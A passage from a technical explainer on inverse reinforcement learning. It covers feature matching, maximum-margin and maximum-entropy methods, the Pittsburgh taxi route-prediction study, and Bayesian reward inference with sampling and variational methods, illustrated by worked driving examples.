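Abbeel and Ng also tried the algorithm on a simulated highway. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second (56 mph), faster than all other traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. Five features recorded which lane the car was in or, if it was off the road, which side it was on. Ten more recorded the distance to the closest car in its lane.

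One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all, then preferred the right lane, the middle lane, the left lane and off-road, in that order. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. The "right lane nice" driver stayed in the right lane but left the road to avoid cars there. The "right lane nasty" driver drove off the road on the right and returned to hit cars. The "middle lane" driver stayed in that lane and ignored everyone else. The researchers ran 30 iterations for each style and chose a policy by inspection. The table shows six of the 15 weights behind each chosen policy. The scale of the weights differs between styles, so they can only be compared within a row.

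| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Right lane nice | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
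| Middle lane | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

The learned policies reproduced all five styles recognisably. The nasty driver spent 11.7% of the time in collisions and the policy learned from it 13.3%, but the policy used the right lane 58% of the time, compared with the driver's 47%. Most of the weights have sensible signs, with collisions penalised in the nice styles and rewarded in the nasty ones.

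The finer details are less reliable. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left lane, but the two lanes have almost equal weights. The penalty for leaving the road on the left is about 12 times the penalty on the right, although the driver's stated priorities included no such difference. This is likely because the demonstration included some driving off the road on the right but none on the left.

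Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee covers performance, not whether the weights are correct. It also applies only to the environment where the demonstrations took place.

### Margins and imperfect drivers

The margin in step 2 causes trouble when the expert is inconsistent. Suppose the driver sometimes makes the brisk merge, sometimes makes the gentle merge and sometimes waits. Only all-zero weights make these three options equally good. Under any other weights, the driver does worse than someone who always takes the best option. Once the algorithm has found all three options, the largest possible margin is therefore 0, and the all-zero weights achieve it.

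Maximum-margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, relaxes the requirement. As Gammelli and colleagues present it, the method minimises ‖w‖² + Cz subject to

w·μ(E) ≥ w·μ(πⱼ) + mⱼ − z

for every alternative policy πⱼ. The required margin mⱼ is larger for policies that act less like the expert, measured for example by the number of states in which they choose a different action. The slack z allows the expert to fall short of these margins, and C sets the price of doing so. The method can therefore return useful weights even when the expert makes mistakes.

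Ziebart and colleagues argued that this method still works poorly when no single reward makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which is common with real people. It also cannot give the probability of a route, because it outputs only a best plan.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues instead modelled the driver's behaviour as a probability distribution over whole trajectories and required its average feature counts to match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions meet this requirement. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip drives in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and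 crosses 12 bridges.

The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out distribution that satisfies the constraints, so it adds no preference that the features do not require. Entropy, the measure of spread, is −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ). To maximise it while matching the features and keeping the probabilities summed to one, introduce a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint: a vector w for the features and a number λ for the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) to zero gives

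−log P(ξ) − 1 + w·Φ(ξ) + λ = 0,

and therefore

P(ξ) = exp(w·Φ(ξ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·Φ(ξ′)).

The normalising sum Z(w) runs over all possible trajectories. This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and the reward weights are the multipliers that enforce the match. The result is a distribution over trajectories for a single weight vector, so it does not represent uncertainty about the weights.

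To find w, we maximise the probability of the demonstrations. The log-probability of one demonstration is w·Φ(ξ) − log Z(w). The derivative of log Z(w) is Σ P(ξ′)Φ(ξ′), the model's expected feature counts, so the gradient is

average demonstrated feature counts − expected feature counts.

If drivers use more interstate than the model predicts, the weight on interstate miles goes up. When the likelihood is at its maximum, the model's expected feature totals match the drivers', so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee also applies.

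For the driver with six brisk merges, three gentle ones and one wait, the fit starts with weights of zero. All three options then have probability 1/3, and the expected features are (1.33, −0.83). The demonstrated average is (2.1, −1.35), so the gradient is (0.77, −0.52). This initially pushes the comfort weight below zero, but later steps reverse that. The weights settle at (2.60, 3.01), where the model gives the three options probabilities of exactly 60%, 30% and 10%. Because the reward is linear in w, the log-likelihood has no separate local maxima.

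However, a unique answer can still be imprecise. If one of the six brisk merges had been gentle, the weights would have been (3.94, 5.10). If a driver merges briskly every time, larger weights always fit the behaviour better, so no finite weights fit best. A penalty on large weights prevents this. Ziebart and colleagues point out that such a penalty is also statistically justified, because it is equivalent to matching the features only to within their sampling error.

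### Adding up the paths

Computing the gradient requires the expected feature counts over all paths, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every path by making two passes through the road network.

In a simple example, a trip has three possible routes. At the first junction, one road leads straight to the destination (route 3), and the other leads to a second junction, where it splits into routes 1 and 2. Every road has a reward of 0, so each route contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum.

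The backward pass starts at the destination with a value of 1. An action's value is the exponential of its reward, multiplied by the value of the place it leads to, and a junction's value is the sum of its actions' values. The second junction therefore has a value of 2 and the first a value of 3. Dividing an action's value by its junction's value gives the probability of taking it. Drivers turn towards the second junction with probability 2/3 and choose each road there with probability 1/2, so every route has probability 1/3.

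The forward pass carries these probabilities forward from the start of the trip: 1 at the first junction, 2/3 at the second, and 1/3 on each of the last roads. Summing them over time gives the expected number of visits to each road, and multiplying by the road's features gives the expected feature counts. The computation grows with the size of the network and the number of steps rather than the number of paths.

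Some earlier methods used a different model, in which the probability of an action depends on the best total reward available after it. At the first junction, both roads lead to equally good routes, so each gets 50%. Route 3 then has a probability of 50%, and routes 1 and 2 have 25% each, although all three have the same reward. On the return trip, the probabilities are different. Researchers call this label bias. It also distorts the learned weights, because if drivers used the three routes equally often, the method would have to assign route 3 a lower reward than the others to match their behavior.

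But the equal split is not always more plausible. If routes 1 and 2 differ only by one side street, the maximum-entropy model still sends two thirds of drivers along those two routes, which is the same near-duplicate problem seen in the Boltzmann model.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the passes published in 2008 do not, in general, compute the required probabilities exactly but only approximate them. Ziebart confirmed this to them, and they also showed that most code available online had inherited the approximation. Their exact version also handles demonstrations of different lengths, and it learned rewards more accurately in their experiments.

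### Actions with random outcomes

On a road network, the turn a driver chooses determines which road comes next. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply exp(w·Φ(ξ)) by the probabilities of the transitions along the trajectory. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this makes the model assign too much probability to risky choices.

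Suppose a safe road has a total reward of 1, and a shortcut gives 3 or −100 with equal probability. The safe trajectory gets a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.7, the lucky shortcut 0.5 × e³ ≈ 10.0, and the unlucky one almost zero. After normalising, the model gives the lucky shortcut a probability of 79%. No driver could achieve that, because even one who always took the shortcut would succeed only half the time. The shortcut's average reward is −48.5, well below the safe road's 1.

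The remedy, which Ziebart and others published in 2010, is to maximise causal entropy. It counts only the randomness in the driver's choices, given what the driver knows at the time, and leaves out the randomness of the world. The backward pass becomes soft value iteration:

Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a),

and the probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The future now enters as an average over outcomes, so the shortcut gets a Q of −48.5 and a probability close to zero. When actions have certain outcomes, this agrees with the 2008 model.

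Snoswell and colleagues give the older formula a rigorous basis by showing that, of all the distributions that match the features, its distribution is closest to the natural randomness of the environment. But this does not mean a driver could produce that distribution, so the objection still applies to any task in which chance matters.

### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 method on their Pittsburgh taxi data, which covered a road network of over 300,000 segments. They divided the GPS traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too cyclic. They trained on 20% of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. Each model received the start and destination of a trip and had to predict the route.

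| Model | Average distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of the distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest time | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The lead over the best rival is statistically significant but only about two percentage points, while the lead over fastest-time routing is nearly ten. Some of the larger lead may reflect poor estimates of travel time, since the fastest-time baseline used speeds based on road type rather than live traffic. Both probabilistic approaches beat maximum-margin planning, which fits the criticism that margin-based methods work poorly with imperfect demonstrations. The best model still missed the 90% mark on 47% of trips.

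In the companion study of the same drivers, Ziebart and colleagues reached 61.0% on this measure, against 44.0% for travel time. They trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20% and added features for the time of day, the day of the week, traffic reports and each individual road segment. The comparison does not separate the effect of more data from that of better features. A separate test on predicting the next turn isolated the time and traffic features, which raised accuracy from 91.0% to 93.2%.

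Those features also let one fixed weight vector represent preferences that depend on the situation. The researchers asked 21 students to choose between routes in six situations, such as rush hour or just after snowfall, and only six students chose the same route every time. A feature for "interstate miles during rush hour" has its own weight, so the choice of route can change while w stays the same.

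### When there are too many trajectories to add up

A robot arm or a car can move in infinitely many ways, so the normalising sum becomes an integral that is usually impossible to compute exactly. One approach is to approximate the integral by replacing the reward with a quadratic function that has the same slope and curvature at the demonstrated trajectory. If the reward curves downwards in every direction there, the exponential of the quadratic is a bell curve, whose integral has a known formula.

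Suppose a car drives past parked cars, and x is its distance in metres from the lane centre, measured away from the parked cars. Its reward is −w₁x² − w₂(x − 1)², where w₁ is the weight on staying in the centre and w₂ is the weight on being a metre further out. This reward is quadratic, so the approximation is exact. The model predicts that x follows a bell curve with mean w₂/(w₁ + w₂) and variance 1/(2(w₁ + w₂)). The average of a driver's positions therefore gives the ratio of the weights, and the spread gives their scale. For example, if the positions average 0.25 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, then w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.5.

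This approximation generally gives a demonstration a high probability if small changes would not improve it and would quickly make it worse. It takes into account only trajectories close to the demonstration, so if the driver steered around an obstacle when braking would have been much better, the better option does not affect the result.

Sampling can cover more varied options. A computer draws trajectories from a convenient distribution q, gives each one the importance weight exp(w·Φ(ξ)) / q(ξ), and uses the weighted average of their features to estimate the expected feature counts. Dividing by q(ξ) corrects for how likely q was to produce each trajectory. If 80% of the samples are brisk merges because q gives them high probability, each one counts for less.

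The estimate is poor when q rarely produces trajectories that score highly under the current weights. Gleave and Toyer describe how guided cost learning, a 2016 method, addresses this by training q with a few steps of reinforcement learning after each reward update, so that the samples move towards high-reward trajectories. It does not have to find the best policy each time, which would take far more computation.

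A simpler option is to replace the integral with a short list of candidates. The taxi study did something similar by restricting the sum to reasonably good routes. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses the candidate motions that the vehicle's own planner samples at each moment. It treats the candidate closest to what the driver did as the driver's choice, then fits non-negative weights by maximum likelihood with a small penalty on their size.

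This is fast, and the fitted weights apply to the same kind of choice that the planner later has to make. But the weights depend on which candidates are in the list. Suppose the planner in the merging example offers only the brisk merge and waiting, and the three gentle merges count as waiting because that is the closest candidate. The data then contain six brisk merges and four waits, which determine only that 3p − 2c = log 1.5 ≈ 0.41, where p is the progress weight and c the comfort weight. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, whereas the full list of three options gave a single pair.

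### What recent work still uses

The 2004 algorithm is now mainly of historical and teaching interest, but researchers still regularly use feature matching and the exponential formula. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) fits its weights with the 2008 likelihood and gradient. *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also combines a linear reward with maximum-entropy IRL. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the causal-entropy version to very large populations of interacting agents and matches features averaged over the long run.

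IRL has since been applied to route choice well beyond one city's taxis. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) generalizes maximum-entropy IRL. Its method uses a probabilistic policy for a limited number of steps, then a planner that needs less computation for the rest of the route. With no limit on the number of steps, the method reduces to the 2008 model.

Other work keeps the likelihood but uses a nonlinear reward. *GoIRL* (2025), which predicts the movements of road users, uses a neural network to compute the reward of each cell in a grid and converts recorded trajectories into sequences of cells. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the reward on a distance between a state's features and the learned parameters. The gradient keeps its form, with the derivative of the reward in place of the features, but the guarantee of a single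 best likelihood and the argument from matching features both depend on linearity. Gleave and Toyer note that nonlinear rewards nevertheless seem to work well in practice.

*SocialTraj* (2025) reduces a driver's preference to a single angle, which represents how the driver weighs other people's interests. It starts from the maximum-entropy likelihood. Because traffic keeps changing, it maintains a probability distribution over the angle and updates it with each new stretch of driving.

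## Keeping a probability distribution over the weights

Maximum-entropy IRL returns one weight vector, whether it learns from ten trips or ten thousand. For the driver with six brisk merges, three gentle ones and one wait, that vector was (2.60, 3.01). If one trip had been different, it would have been (3.94, 5.10). The vector doesn't include how uncertain the weights are, so a car that stores only the vector has no basis for deciding whether to ask the driver another question or to drive more cautiously in the meantime.

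The alternative is to store a belief that assigns a probability to every weight vector the person might have. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate this with an expert who keeps taking an action that leads at random to one of three states. A high reward in any of the three would explain the behaviour, so a method that returns one reward function has to discard two reasonable explanations. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), Choi and Kim suggested reading maximum-margin planning and maximum-entropy IRL as methods that find the most probable reward in such a belief. Neither method returns how widely the belief spreads around that reward or whether it has other peaks.

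### Bayes' rule for weights

Bayes' rule turns data D into a belief about the weights:

P(w | D) = P(D | w) P(w) / P(D).

The prior P(w) is the probability of w before the data arrive. The likelihood P(D | w), which usually comes from the Boltzmann model, is the probability that a person with weights w would produce these data. The posterior P(w | D) is the updated belief. Since P(D) is the same for every w, we can multiply each prior by its likelihood and rescale the results to add up to one.

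Suppose a car considers only the weights w1 = (0.8, 0.2), w2 = (0.5, 0.5) and w3 = (0.2, 0.8), and gives each a prior of 1/3. It shows the driver the brisk merge (A) and the gentle merge (B), and the driver picks B. With β = 1, the likelihood of this answer is 0.21 under w1, 0.44 under w2 and 0.69 under w3. Dividing each likelihood by the sum of all three gives posteriors of about 0.16, 0.33 and 0.51.

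The posterior then serves as the prior for the next answer. If the driver picks A the second time, the belief becomes 0.27, 0.39 and 0.34, and it would be the same if the answers had come in the opposite order. Successive updates can also use different kinds of evidence. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) start from a belief based on demonstrations and refine it with comparisons.

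With more than three candidates, it matters how we summarise the belief. Suppose the weights sum to one and the progress weight p has a uniform prior from 0 to 1. After the driver picks B once, the most probable value of p is 0, meaning the driver cares only about comfort. But the mean is 0.36, and there is a 29% chance that progress counts for more than comfort. The mean lies in the narrow range where the gentle merge ranks first, although the probability that p is in that range is only 11%.

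Ramachandran and Amir recommend using the mean of the distribution as the reward estimate, because it minimises the expected squared error. They add that the most probable reward is less representative when the distribution has several peaks, as it typically does in IRL.

The prior matters most when data are scarce. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for someone with no idea of the rewards, a prior concentrated near zero if most states hardly matter, and one with peaks at both extremes if a few states are goals. They also prove that Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm returns the most probable reward under a type of concentrated prior when an optimal expert's policy is fully known. The algorithm's way of choosing among rewards that fit the policy therefore amounts to a prior. Some changes to the weights, such as potential-based shaping, do not affect behaviour. The likelihood is the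 same for all weights that differ only in these ways, so the prior alone determines their relative probability, however much data is collected.

### A planning problem for every candidate

In a comparison, the car can compute both rewards directly from the features. A demonstration consists of actions whose consequences come later, so Ramachandran and Amir base the likelihood on each action's long-run value. This is Q(s, a), the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

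P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over the actions b available in the state. The likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product over its steps.

The Q values depend on w, so the algorithm must plan again for each new candidate. For example, ignoring discounting and the cost of the turn itself, turning onto the slip road is worth as much as the best option available there. That is 2.0 under w1, 0.5 under w2 and 0 under w3. The algorithm has to find the best merge under each weight vector before it can compute the likelihood of the turn. Scoring an action by its best continuation also brings back the label bias that Ziebart and colleagues criticised.

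Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, reduces computation by moving through the possible rewards in small steps. After each step, it checks whether the best policy for the previous reward is still best. If not, a few rounds of an ordinary planning algorithm are usually enough to update it. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, PolicyWalk's estimates were much closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies were better. The simulated experts were imperfect, which Bayesian IRL allows for. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that Bayesian IRL can also learn from fragments of demonstrations or even isolated state-action pairs.

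Ramachandran and Amir also proved that PolicyWalk approaches the true posterior in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of states N. The proof assumes a uniform prior and rewards no larger than a constant divided by N. At a fixed β, rewards this small make all choices look nearly random, so the data can shift the belief only by a limited factor. The guarantee therefore covers only weak evidence, which is the easy case for a sampler, though Ramachandran and Amir argue that the limit on rewards is no real restriction because the rewards can be scaled up afterwards.

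### The sum in the denominator

The maximum-entropy model treats a demonstration as one choice among whole trajectories, which requires the normalising sum Z(w) = Σ exp(β w·Φ(ξ′)). This sum depends on w, so it cannot be dropped the way P(D) can.

Suppose the driver demonstrates B when A, B and waiting (W) are all possible. Under w1, exp(R(B)) is 2.01, but the three exponentials add up to 10.40, so the likelihood is only 0.19. Under w3, exp(R(B)) is 0.82 and the sum is 2.19, so the likelihood is 0.37. The table shows the posterior for equal priors and β = 1, with and without dividing by the sum.

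| Calculation | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the full sum | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| With only the largest term of the sum | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Without the sum | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Without the sum, progress counted from the brisk merge | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Dropping the sum reverses the ranking. The gentle merge has a high reward under w1, so the calculation favours w1, but it does not account for the fact that a driver with w1 would usually have merged briskly. More data make the error worse. After ten identical demonstrations, the correct posterior probability of w3 is 0.80, while the calculation without the sum gives w1 a probability of 0.99.

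The last row of the table subtracts 3 from the progress of every option, so that the brisk merge counts as zero. This shift cannot matter to the driver, and it does not change the correct posterior. Without the sum, however, the belief now favours w3, so the result depends on where an engineer happened to set each feature's zero.

Bıyık and colleagues write the likelihood of a demonstration without the sum. They state that the probability of a demonstration is proportional to exp(β w·Φ(ξ)), which is true when comparing trajectories under one w, but they then use that expression to compare different values of w. Their method uses demonstrations only to set the starting belief. The likelihood of each later comparison includes the sum over the trajectories offered, so enough answers can correct a bad starting belief.

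In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) worked out that dropping the sum is harmless only if it has the same value for every weight vector under consideration. For a linear reward and weight vectors of equal length, they say this happens only if the feature counts of all possible trajectories form a sphere centred at zero. This condition is slightly too strict, because an evenly filled ball would also work, but the feature counts must be symmetric in every direction. Few robot tasks meet this requirement. In the merging example, no option has negative progress or positive comfort.

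Ramachandran and Amir also treat the sum as a constant in their posterior. Later versions, such as the one in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), write out the sum over actions, although Hoegerman and Losey list that paper among those that do not explicitly account for the sum. Summing over single actions is easy once the Q values are known, because a state often has only a few actions, but summing over whole trajectories is difficult.

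Two shortcuts are common in that case. One averages exp(βR) over randomly drawn trajectories. The other uses only the trajectory with the highest reward. The table's second row uses this second shortcut, and its ranking is right, but its probabilities are off by up to seven percentage points before rounding. Hoegerman and Losey found that random draws work better when β is low. When β is high, the best trajectory makes up most of the sum, and a random sample can easily miss it.

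### Grids, samples and bell curves

The simplest way to store a belief is a grid of candidate weight vectors with a probability for each. Updates are exact for those candidates, but a grid with 20 values for each of five weights has 3.2 million entries. A particle approximation replaces the grid with a few hundred or a few thousand randomly chosen vectors. After many answers, a few of these vectors may have nearly all the probability.

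In both representations, certainty is relative to the candidate weights. Suppose the driver's true weights are (0.4, 0.6), which rank the gentle merge first, but the car considers only w1, w2 and w3. Over hundreds of comparisons between A and B, the belief will converge on w2, whose predictions come closest to the driver's choices. The belief will then show almost no remaining uncertainty, even though w2 ranks the brisk merge first.

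Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods avoid a fixed list by wandering through weight space. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for learning rewards from comparisons, describe beliefs made of samples as the widely used choice. A standard algorithm for drawing the samples is Metropolis–Hastings:

1. Start from any weight vector w.
2. Propose a new vector w′ near w.
3. Multiply prior by likelihood for both vectors, and divide the result for w′ by the result for w.
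4. If this ratio is at least 1, move to w′. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay at w if the move fails.
5. Record the current vector and return to step 2.

In the version of the example where p can be anything from 0 to 1, suppose the chain is at p = 0.5 after the driver has picked B over A, where the likelihood is 0.44. A proposal of 0.4 has a likelihood of 0.52, so the chain always accepts it. A proposal of 0.6 has a likelihood of 0.35, so the chain accepts it 81% of the time. In the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability, and the average of the recorded values approaches the posterior mean of 0.36. The algorithm never has to compute P(D), because it cancels in step 3.

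The size of the proposed steps is a compromise, because large steps often land on improbable weights and are rejected, while small ones produce long runs of nearly identical samples. A chain can also spend a long time around one peak without finding another. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) reports that in early experiments, sampling was slower and noisier than a gradient method that returns a single estimate. The researchers dropped sampling because they had averaged the samples into one reward anyway, so the extra computation had little benefit.

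If the likelihood contains a sum over all trajectories, the ratio in step 3 contains Z(w) and Z(w′), which do not cancel. Hoegerman and Losey adopted a method from statistics, double Metropolis–Hastings, that removes them. For each proposal w′, the computer also generates an imaginary demonstration ξ′ of the kind a person with weights w′ would give. For one real demonstration ξ and equal priors, the ratio becomes

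exp(β[R(ξ, w′) − R(ξ, w)]) × exp(β[R(ξ′, w) − R(ξ′, w′)]).

Suppose the driver has demonstrated B, the chain is at w3 and the proposal is w1. The first factor is e^0.9 ≈ 2.5, so without the second factor the chain would always move to w1. A driver with w1 usually merges briskly, so the imaginary demonstration is usually A. In that case the second factor is e^−3, the product of the two is about 0.12, and the chain moves only 12% of the time.

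Hoegerman and Losey tested this on simulated robot arms that pushed a box, closed a door or poured coffee, with 100 simulated people per task and three demonstrations from each. Double Metropolis–Hastings gave the lowest error on every task, and ignoring the sum gave the highest. On a small test problem, Double Metropolis–Hastings took 20% longer than the two shortcuts. It needs a second sampling process to generate the imaginary demonstrations, so its accuracy depends on running both processes for long enough.

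A Gaussian approximation represents the posterior as a bell curve and stores only its mean and covariance matrix. For five weights, this takes 20 numbers instead of millions. The curve can be fitted by finding the peak of the posterior and measuring how sharply it curves there. However, a bell curve can be a poor match for the posterior's shape. After one answer in the merging example, the belief about p is highest at the edge of the range, and a symmetric bell curve around the mean would assign probability to negative values of p. A single bell curve also cannot represent two separate explanations of the same behaviour.

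Variational inference chooses a convenient family of distributions, often Gaussian, and adjusts a member q of that family until it is as close as possible to the posterior. It does this by maximising

E[log P(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ P(w)),

where the average is over weights drawn from q, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far q has moved from the prior. The first term rewards weights that explain the data, and the second discourages certainty that the data do not justify. This turns inference into an optimisation problem that gradient methods can solve quickly, but the answer can be no better than the chosen family allows.

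*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced AVRIL, the first variational method for Bayesian IRL. One neural network outputs a mean and variance for the reward, another estimates the Q values, and a constraint keeps the two consistent, so AVRIL doesn't have to plan repeatedly. But the second network gives only a single estimate of each Q value, and tying the rewards to it makes the distribution over rewards far too narrow.

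### Making the inference fast enough

Inferring the weights from rankings requires no planning. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) compared every pair of 12 mediocre demonstrations of an Atari game, which gave 66 comparisons. They ranked each pair by true game score rather than by human judgement. Before inferring the weights, they trained a neural network to compute 64 features from the screen and then kept it fixed. Because the reward is linear, each demonstration's feature counts need to be computed only once, and testing a new w takes a few multiplications.

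A laptop produced 100,000 samples of the weights in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor for one sample. On all five games tested, a policy trained on the mean reward beat the best demonstration. The mean was also a safer choice than the most probable weights. In the racing game Enduro, it led to an average score of 488, compared with 135 for the most probable weights. The most probable weights did better on two games, but only by a small margin.

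The belief also helped to detect a loophole in the learned reward. In the shooting game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing scored zero points but kept the game running until the emulator timed out. Its learned reward averaged 102.5 over the belief, compared with 57.6 for the best of four trained policies. But at the fifth percentile of the belief, its learned reward was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for that trained policy.

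The same check was misleading in Breakout, in which the player breaks bricks with a ball. A policy that scored 401 points had a fifth percentile of −370, far below the 1.0 of a policy that never released the ball. Brown and colleagues suggest that this happened because no demonstration had scored more than 32, so the data could not rule out that hitting the upper bricks was bad. A low percentile can therefore result from unfamiliar behaviour as well as bad behaviour. Adding one ranked run of each policy corrected the order.

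Rankings are not always available, and with more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings from people, standard Bayesian IRL did better in small gridworlds. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, speed up inference from demonstrations by reversing the calculation. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes Q values and then computes the reward they imply:

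R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ in the next state. If turning onto the slip road is worth 2.0 and the best merge there is also worth 2.0, the turn itself must have a reward of 0 (again without discounting). This takes one step, whereas going from rewards to Q values means solving a planning problem. It also makes gradients easy to compute, so the sampler can propose distant weights that are still probable. The table gives the seconds of computation per effectively independent sample.

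| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk is about 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Gradients alone account for a factor of 13, and working with Q values accounts for a further factor of 24.

In the smallest gridworld, the full posterior revealed a second explanation for the expert's behavior. The expert always headed for a final square worth 10 points, but ending the episode there could also have been a way to avoid worse squares. The posterior therefore included mildly negative rewards for the final square, but only in samples where other squares were negative too. On larger control tasks, ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours, compared with one to five minutes for AVRIL.

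In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) combined the two ideas. Their method, QVIRL, fits a Gaussian distribution to the Q values, including the correlations between them, and derives a distribution over rewards from it. They tested it on 100 random gridworlds of 64 squares, with five demonstrations of five steps each. The true reward of a square fell inside the 90% interval 90% of the time for QVIRL, 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for AVRIL. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100, policies optimized for each method's mean reward scored 71 for QVIRL, 75 for ValueWalk and −22 for AVRIL.

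QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from screen images and 20 demonstrations, scoring close to a leading method that doesn't produce a probability distribution over rewards. Bajgar and colleagues call QVIRL the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels. Brown and colleagues had already inferred distributions over Atari rewards from screen images, but they used rankings and fixed the features in advance.

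ValueWalk and QVIRL infer a reward for each state and action instead of a few weights. Only a small subset of all possible Q values corresponds to a weighted sum of, say, five features, and random proposals would almost never fall in that subset. Gaining speed therefore means losing the short list of trade-offs that an engineer can read.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) makes a Gaussian belief practical for a neural network reward learned from comparisons. A full covariance matrix would have an entry for every pair of network parameters. Zhou and Biyik instead train the network briefly, find the 200 directions in which its parameters changed most, and keep a belief only about movement along those directions. An extended Kalman filter updates the mean and covariance after each answer without going back to earlier ones.

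On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, this method was about five times as fast as training an ensemble of five networks, and over 40 times as fast as MCMC on the network's last layer. It predicted new answers at least as well as the four other methods tested. Most of the answers were synthetic and followed the Boltzmann model. With labels from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to the annotators' differing preferences, which a distribution with a single peak fits poorly.

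### When the belief is confidently wrong

If the prior and the model of human choice are both right, Bayes' rule guarantees that a 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time on average. In the gridworld tests of QVIRL, the true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution and the demonstrators followed the Boltzmann model. The good result therefore shows that QVIRL approximates the posterior accurately, but not that the posterior would be right about a person whose choices don't follow the Boltzmann model.

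The rationality coefficient β is a weak point because designers usually set it by hand. Suppose a driver with weights w1 and β = 1 answers the question about A and B ten times and picks A eight times, which is typical for those values. If β is set to 1 in the car's model, w1 gets a probability of 0.77. If it is set to 5, w2 gets a probability above 0.999, because the product of β and the reward difference under w2 is then 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, almost the same as the driver's true 1 × 1.3 = 1.3. Since the two products are so close, further answers of this kind would not reveal the mistake.

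The harm from a wrong β depends on how the scale of the weights is fixed. If the weights can be any length, a β that is too high only makes them shorter and leaves their ratio correct. Bıyık and colleagues limit the length to at most 1, so the weights can still shrink to offset a β that is too high, but they may not be able to grow enough to offset one that is too low. APReL also lets users learn the parameters of the human model along with the weights, which requires varied questions. Both explanations above fit the answers about A and B, but they predict different answers about B and W. A driver with w1 and β = 1 picks B 67% of the time, while one with w2 and β = 5 picks it 78% of the time.

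Correlated answers cause overconfidence even when β is right. The usual update multiplies the likelihoods of all answers, which assumes that each one depends only on the weights and the current question. If the driver picks B over A once and then repeats that answer from memory four times, the probability of w3 rises to 0.90, although it should stay at 0.51 after the first answer because the repeats add no evidence.

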